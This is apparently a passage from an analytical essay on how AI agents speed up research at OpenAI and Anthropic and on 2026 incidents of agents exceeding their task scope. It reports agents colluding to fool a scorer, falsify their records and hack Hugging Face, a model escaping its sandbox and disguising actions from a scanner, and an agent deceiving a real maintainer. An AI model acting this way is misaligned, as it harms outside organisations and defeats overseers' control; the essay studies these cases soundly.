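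An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person redoes the failures, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2.1 hours, which is about 1.4 times faster. With a 79% success rate, it is about 2.7 times faster. But if checking took an hour and a half, delegating at 46% would be slightly slower than doing the task by hand.

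### Six phases of AI research

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases. The table sets OpenAI's findings beside them:

| Phase | What it includes | Where OpenAI's agents stand |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | High-level planning is a minimal share of what they write |
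| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Researchers still credit people with most of the core ideas |
| Build | Code and datasets | 25% success on code for serving models, 29% on building environments for training and testing |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving | 79% success on monitoring training runs, 35% on launching them |
| Analyze | Interpreting experiments, models and outside work | Use has grown, but staff think they judge the quality of code and data better than agents do |
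| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status reports and decisions | Use has grown, but staff also consider themselves better judges of scientific writing |

Agents are also good at answering technical questions, succeeding 72% of the time. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

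The rates within a phase vary so much that an average would be misleading. Monitoring and launching a training run both belong to "Run", but a bad launch can waste a lot of computing time. The phases also aren't equally important. A laboratory could automate five completely and still depend on a few people to decide what to do next.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of work that AI does, rather than counting hours. It uses another Epoch scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

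Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it by itself. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

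"Leads" is misleading here, because the person who writes the high-level prompt has already chosen the problem and the supervisor can reject the result. Anthropic could in principle reach 100% on this measure while people still chose every project.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to make the ratings, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The ratings may therefore overstate Claude's contribution, or miss work that people did without writing it down. Outside engineers could check this by rating a sample of the same tasks. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for rating errors to explain, unless the method or the records also changed, but the exact share is uncertain.

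### Why ten times faster isn't ten times faster

Suppose agents make 80% of a laboratory's work ten times faster and leave the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest. The speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Even if the automated part took no time at all, the project would still need 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally used to calculate how much faster a program would run with extra processors. The unchanged work also takes up a larger share of the project, rising in this example from 20% to about 71%.

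As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's ability to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's index could mean. Suppose that the 26% of work Claude leads goes ten times faster, another 64% goes twice as fast, and 10% doesn't change. The old workload would take 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of the time, a speed-up of about 2.2. Most of the gain comes from work where people and Claude collaborate. So a laboratory can speed up a great deal before its agents work alone, and a low score for full autonomy is little reassurance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, made a related criticism in May, saying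 that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but the laboratory's mix may change. If experiments become easy to set up, researchers can try ten ideas instead of spending a week arguing about which one to pick, and the calculation will underestimate the gain. The gain will be smaller if all ten experiments have to wait for the same chips.

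### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

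METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but says this estimate is also very uncertain (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

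These findings are closer than they look. AI's 80% share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would by itself amount to a speed-up of roughly 1.7, which is still less than twofold. METR's data also include models that finished training after the August report. Anthropic also asked how fast it would be without AI, while METR compared this year with an earlier period when researchers already had some help from AI. Still, METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

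Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

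METR's estimate might be too high, it says, because the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But laboratories also spend on staff, data and smaller experiments, so METR and the economists could both be partly right.

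The change appears much smaller on OpenAI's own index. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024. Even this small gap could be misleading, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. But if heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace, OpenAI's figures should show a larger increase.

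### Twelve times as productive, according to the staff

Anthropic employees estimated a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

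METR has a good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 experiment, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on software they knew well. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made the tasks take 19% longer, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the experiment shows that programmers can misjudge whether AI helped even with work they have just done.

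OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times per person. That assumes output is proportional to the number of people. If six people without agents could do more than 60% of the work of ten, perhaps because all ten were waiting for the same computers, the implied speed-up would be smaller. The answers are also hypothetical.

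### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam thinks that forecasts of rapid self-improvement rely too heavily on benchmarks. By early 2026, the longest software tasks that agents completed 80% of the time on METR's benchmark were four hours long. Naam calculates that the equivalent for real work was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible or ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that use the capabilities index to extend METR's trend give figures 33 and 41 times as long.

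Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the software might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, but it explains only part of a 33-fold difference. The rest is probably because real work is messier than a benchmark. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a test, while a colleague's request often leaves out something important.

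The choice of 80% also matters more than it might seem. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. Fitting this rule to OpenAI's November figures for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives:

| Task length that agents complete | March | October | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
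| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This is a crude fit to two points, and the 80% figures are far outside the range of the data. It uses OpenAI's unadjusted rates, so its agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, it shows how people can look at the same agents and see either rapid progress or very little, because agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones.

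The relevant row depends on what the agent is for. A researcher who checks each result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. An unattended research loop needs much greater reliability, because errors accumulate. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each step right has only about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right, unless it can detect its mistakes and try again. So METR's claim that AI has sped up supervised research at Anthropic is compatible with Naam's claim that agents are a long way from running a laboratory.

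### Does the speed-up feed itself?

In recursive self-improvement, each new model makes research faster, but the easy improvements go first, so the next improvement usually takes more work. If each model makes research k times as fast as the last one did, and each improvement takes d times as much work as the one before, the time between models changes by a factor of d/k. That time gets shorter only if k is greater than d.

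If k is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the factor is 0.8. A laboratory that took 12 months to build one model would take 9.6 months for the next and 7.7 for the one after that. If the values are swapped, the times grow to 15 months and then almost 19. AI speeds up the research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

The first case can't continue forever, because it would imply infinitely many new models within five years. If a training run always took at least three months, the time needed for each new model would stop shrinking after about four years, although a lot could happen before then.

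METR's figure of 1.9 suggests that Anthropic has recently been in the accelerating case, but the company's spending was also growing, so nobody can infer k or d from that figure. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

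Amodei and Pachocki both take the possibility seriously enough to call for slower development. According to McCandlish, METR thinks the pace could increase further by default, although it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The successes of Anthropic's alignment agents are consistent with that conclusion, because people chose the problems and built the tests. I think AI is now more likely than not producing a moderate speed-up at Anthropic, but the evidence for a self-sustaining one is weak.

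Safety research would also have to speed up for people to keep control of such a process. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic points out that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety work can take a lot of time without needing many chips. At OpenAI, the recorded work of people in safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than in any other major research area. That growth came from new hires and researchers who changed fields, so it doesn't show that agents are making safety research faster.

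### An experiment that could settle it

A laboratory could run a randomised trial to measure how much newer agents speed up its research. It would take 70 research projects with the same kind of goal, such as reducing the computing power needed to reach a certain score by 10%. Half the teams would use the newest agents, and the other half a fixed set from a year earlier. Every team would have the same number of people and the same computing budget for experiments. A project would count as finished only when its method worked on a larger model and on tests the team hadn't seen.

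Seventy projects should be enough to detect a large effect. If project times typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up.

The laboratory would then repeat the trial with each new generation of agents, while the comparison teams kept the old ones. The growing gap between the two groups would show k, how much each generation adds. Any increase in the time the comparison teams took to achieve another 10% would show d, how quickly improvements are getting harder. The trial would miss delays that affect the whole company, such as a shortage of reviewers or chips, so the laboratory would also need to track its overall progress against its total spending.

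This would be expensive, because half the teams would have to work with outdated tools. But it would avoid much of the problem that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence, because outside evaluators could check the trial and publish k and d without revealing how any of the improvements worked.

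## Do systems that act on their own initiative stay within their task?

An agent that works unsupervised for days has to decide for itself what to do when it gets stuck. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed cases of agents going beyond the scope of their task. In several cases, the agents broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the task.

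An agent may leave its scope because it misunderstands what it is allowed to do, because it knowingly takes a forbidden step to help with its assignment, or because it has started to pursue a goal it set itself. Clearer instructions would prevent many misunderstandings, but they would do little about an agent that ignores limits it already understands. A self-set goal would be more worrying still, because changing or finishing the assignment wouldn't remove it.

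### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and said that agents would fail if they got the flag another way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It left off several safeguards found in its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

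ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Before July, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, on much more ordinary work. OpenAI's technical report starts with a training run on 8 May, in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents it couldn't open. It kept trying for a long time, and it tried and failed to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file about proteins left a note on a shared internal service, in case another agent had a copy. Other agents found the notes and began to leave their own.

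In late June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the service as a message board. The people on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July, after the agents overloaded the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new board with a request for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their chains of thought. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk. They took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use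 of its models for the analysis.)

About 1,200 agents used the board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they set out to fool the scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Groups of agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify the record of their own commands, and discover how the scoring program worked. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, so that others could learn from the result.

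OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flag on the first night and passed.

The agents looked for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets that include records of other agents' test runs. On 10 July an agent gained access to several users' accounts, and the next day the group got into the company's own systems. By that afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data.

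A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster before the company's security staff began to investigate on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a day later.

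### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons that appeared in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have more than one tag.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
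| Getting login details or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for around 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI gives more weight to looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. On either account, the agents were trying to pass their test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis, had a similar impression. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

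The agents generally knew they had left their scope. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about giving people tumours for cancer research, it refused and gave good reasons. Many of the July agents also wrote down good reasons to refuse, but continued anyway.

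A few agents refused. One called the attack clearly unethical and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that had asked obeyed the veto, even though the board was full of agents cheating on their tests. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

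These findings have serious weaknesses. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could redact non-public information from their report. The sequence of events is much better established than the counts in the table, because Hugging Face published its own timeline.

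### A discovery posted without permission

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case much closer to ordinary research. In an internal evaluation, the model that had settled Erdős's problem about equal distances between points in a plane worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. The model found a change to the training method that made a significant difference.

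OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but contest entrants were supposed to submit theirs publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the contest's instructions. When its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a way around the block and then posted its results publicly.

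The model made a useful discovery in the same run in which it left its scope. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 used the discovery in its own entry and gave credit.

The model seems to have first misunderstood its instructions and then pursued a subgoal beyond the scope of its task. The instructions were contradictory, so it may well have chosen GitHub over Slack by mistake. But the block on outside access was also a kind of instruction, and the model spent an hour trying to get around it. Earlier models in the same position had tried less hard and given up on the submission.

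The same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner, and openly told its user so. OpenAI found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions as it worked, and that training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests some agents go beyond their scope partly because they forget it, though the July agents could often still state theirs.

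### Tests that reached real people

In late July AISI was running a challenge in which an agent had to find a piece of protected data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

The most serious of these came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI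 has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 for Sol (3%). But the comparison is weak because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents built on what it had left.

AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended but still went outside it. AISI hadn't told the agents what they weren't allowed to do on the internet, and it still isn't sure when they understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

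Anthropic announced similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An agent told to attack a practice target in a misconfigured test could easily mistake a real organisation for its target, so these incidents are the most likely to be cases of misunderstood scope. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

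OpenAI had more trouble after it tightened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The consequences seem to have been small, but OpenAI was already watching for this kind of behaviour when it happened.

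### How often does it happen?

People learned of most of these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how common the behaviour is. A test that AISI reported in September gives a better idea. In the test, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra ran in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

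These figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may not be more willing than Sol to leave its scope. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the test would give the same results. Developers could therefore see more unauthorised attacks as models improve, even if the models are no more inclined to attempt them. AISI would need to count attempts as well to distinguish willingness from ability.

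In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company has little reason to give up a release over a problem it considers trivial, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not solved this problem two months after the Hugging Face attack. The decision doesn't show why the model went out of scope.

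### Sorting the cases

The cases with enough detail to sort look like this:

| Case | What people asked for | Likeliest explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Break into test software through one specified flaw | A subgoal pursued beyond scope | Some agents took up other agents' goals |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Train a small language model in fewer steps and report on Slack | A misunderstanding, then a subgoal pursued beyond scope | The instructions conflicted |
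| AISI's ten runs | Find protected data on a simulated network | A subgoal pursued beyond scope | The agents may have thought the people were fictional |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Complete cybersecurity tests | Misunderstood scope | A faulty set-up doesn't reveal what the agents believed |

Most of the serious behaviour involved pursuing subgoals, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. A surprisingly modest goal was enough to produce it, since many of the agents attacked a company in order to pass a test.

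### Has any system set its own goal?

The best candidates for systems that left their task on their own initiative are among the July agents. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. Others sacrificed their own attempts for experiments whose results they would never see, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and it didn't help those agents with their own tasks.

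But there are more ordinary explanations. Many volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing because they had seen the flag too early, so they had little to lose by helping. The group was also still trying to pass ExploitGym. An agent that helps a second agent with its test adopts a goal that people assigned to the second agent, which is quite different from inventing one.

Training may explain the rest. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. If so, training gave the agents the goal of helping each other, and they pursued it where OpenAI didn't want them to.

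Another possible case comes from a test that OpenAI ran on the long-running model, with new safeguards, before restoring access to it. The model detected that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other computers that belonged to its user, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could find no good reason for this and judged it low in severity. But the lack of a good reason isn't evidence of a goal, since the model may have been searching badly for the missing resource.

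No case from 2026 clearly shows a self-set goal. The agents that helped others to their own detriment come closest. The investigation couldn't establish what they were doing because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

To show that a system had set its own goal, investigators would need to find it pursuing the same aim across unrelated assignments, including after it had finished them or when the pursuit lowered its score. They would also have to check that nothing in its training had rewarded that aim, which requires access that outsiders rarely get. METR wants independent researchers to have that access, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR would like them to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something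 worse in other circumstances. Public records are little help for now because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, companies report to incident databases voluntarily and the entries usually leave out the agent's chain of thought.

Researchers could test the best candidate directly by giving agents tasks they can finish and telling them exactly how the scoring works, so that they have nothing to gain from studying the scorer. Each agent would see a request for help from an agent with a different task, and would lose part of its own score if it helped. A second group would use a version of the model that never received team training. With 200 runs in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of helping from 20% to 10%.

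If helping largely disappeared without team training, it would be a side effect of that training. If agents without team training still accepted lower scores to help, the case that helping is a self-set goal would be much stronger. Even if the model picked up the habit from human writing, the goal could still be self-set, since people's own goals also have histories.

### Were the tests unfair?

The July results are a poor guide to what a customer's chatbot will do, because OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards on purpose. OpenAI later found that models attempting ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. It also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These figures come from OpenAI, but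 the effect is large enough to take seriously.

They are a better guide to what may happen inside a laboratory, where developers train and test models before the usual safeguards are in place. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough there either. Suppose 10% of agents would leave their scope on a difficult kind of task, and safeguards reduce this to 0.1%. Anthropic has run about 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform. If all of them were doing that kind of task, about 30 would still leave their scope, and one of them could post instructions for the rest.

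Another objection is that the environments were broken. Impossible tasks, missing files and contradictory instructions clearly made things worse, but they don't explain the AISI runs in which the agent had a permitted way to solve the challenge. Ordinary work is also full of missing files and contradictory instructions, so the same behavior could occur there even if the objection is right. The agents that started leaving notes for each other in May weren't doing a hacking test, and OpenAI hadn't meant to give them impossible tasks.

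Critics can also fairly point out that we hear about the worst runs, which should affect how people read the numbers. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. The investigators had records only for agents that used the board, so the finding that over 90% joined the attack applies only to agents already on it. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs.

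Selection can make rare behaviour look common, but these incidents did happen. Hugging Face had to shut intruding agents out of its systems, Mythos 5's package ran on 15 computers, and a human maintainer had to spot malicious code before it reached the project's users. It is hard to believe that the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' new models, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and AISI, which has no model to sell, reported its own mistakes.

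### When nobody knows whether the task is possible

ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident, but such tasks are normal in research, where nobody knows in advance whether a conjecture has a proof within reach or whether any compound will do what a chemist wants. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems on its first attempt. Like the agent that started the message board, a research agent will often have no permitted method that works.

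OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. That should work well when a file is missing. It is harder to apply to open problems, because an agent that stops as soon as a problem looks impossible will rarely solve one that has been open for decades. The persistence that made OpenAI's long-running model useful for mathematics also led it to get out of its sandbox.

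Research also benefits from methods that nobody foresaw, so a list of approved methods would defeat the purpose. In most of the 2026 cases, the agents used other people's accounts and computers or tried to deceive people, so judging them didn't require settling subtle questions about methods. A laboratory can let an agent try any idea while strictly limiting what it can access. These limits wouldn't prevent every bad shortcut, since the imaginary agent that designs a coating to hide rust never touches anyone else's property. But they would cover the worst of what has actually happened, provided that they hold without the agent's cooperation, because the July agents broke the rule even though they could state it.

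Working in groups makes it harder for agents to stay within their task. Agents that share results waste less time, so Anthropic's alignment agents share a forum, and the 936 agents in the alphaXiv study created 229 chat rooms. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is now trying to train its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Research agents will need to do that while still taking other agents' ideas seriously, even when a message contains both a good idea and an improper order.

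Finally, research agents have their work judged by a reviewer, a monitor or a program that scores papers. The July agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a judge that didn't exist. If OpenAI had told them exactly how it would score them, most would probably have submitted the flags they had worked out on the first night, and the attack might never have happened. OpenAI would then have had excellent scores from agents that had cheated. A laboratory that explains its scoring to research agents may likewise get fewer break-ins but more false results, which are harder to notice.

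## Can people check and stop research they did not direct?

A false result does little damage if somebody catches it before others build on it. People who directed the research can check its results more easily because they know what they asked for, roughly how many attempts it took and what would count as an answer. If the system picked the question, reviewers have to work all this out from the records it leaves.

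### What research systems leave for a reviewer

Ding and colleagues looked for those records in the papers and public code of 24 research systems, most of them built for machine learning:

| What the developers disclose | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person has input | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How they selected the results they report | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
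| Any method of checking that an idea is new | 38% |

A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what the system did. A reviewer who has neither can run the code, get a different answer and not know whether the original result was luck. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code still runs, so the usable share may be lower than 83%. A third of the systems also come with no account of how their developers selected the results, and a result is much weaker evidence if it is the best of 200 attempts.

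The percentages come from one reader's coding. A second reader checked ten systems and agreed with the first 90% of the time on released material but only 60% of the time on novelty checks and selection, so the figures for code and seeds are more reliable.

Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next step. Only one of them, a 2020 materials-discovery platform called CAMEO, includes an outside check in that loop, by measuring a sample and using the measurement to choose the next experiment. It doesn't use a language model. In seven of the others, an internal score triggers the next run. The eighth system's developers claim a closed loop, but their released material doesn't demonstrate one. ChatBattery, a language-model system, comes close to having an outside check because chemists make the material it recommends. But they test only the final candidate, so a mistake halfway through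 could affect every later step.

This finding covers a small sample, and Ding and colleagues agree that FunSearch and the theorem-proving systems have real checkers. They rank the possible checks in eight tiers. Formal verifiers such as Lean are at the top, followed by executable tests (running a program to see if it works) and physical measurements. The bottom tiers are human judgment, weak signals and a model's own assessment.

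The strength of the checks varies over the course of a research project. A new hypothesis gets only someone's opinion of whether it is novel and plausible. Code and experiments get much stronger checks, but another language model often reviews the finished paper. The checks are therefore weakest in deciding what is worth studying and whether the result is real, the two decisions a self-directed system would take over from people. Reviewers who score ideas one at a time also can't tell when a thousand "novel" proposals are variations on a few templates.

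### What it means to pass a check

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system claims 1,000 results and 5% of them are true. A check passes 90% of the true results and 10% of the false ones. That gives 45 true results and 95 false ones, so the share of passing results that are true is

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The share of claims passing a check that are actually true depends heavily on how many were true to begin with. With the same check, that share would be 69% if 20% of all the claims were true, but only 8% if 1% were. A specialist who chose the question usually has some idea of how likely a claim is to be true, but someone who receives a finished paper from a system that chose its own question, and may have left out failed attempts without saying so, doesn't know whether the starting figure is closer to 20% or 1%.

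A second check of the same quality would raise the share from 32% to 81% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the second check instead passed half of the false results that the first check missed, the share would reach only 46%. Two copies of one model reading the same manuscript are probably closer to the second case. Running the code is a better second check because it uses different evidence. In the alphaXiv study, it exposed flaws that reviewers of the text had missed.

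At four hours a claim, even the first round of checking would take one person about two years. Laboratories will have to automate much of this work, so they need to measure how often the automatic reviewer is wrong by testing it on claims they already know to be true or false.

### Watching the agent work

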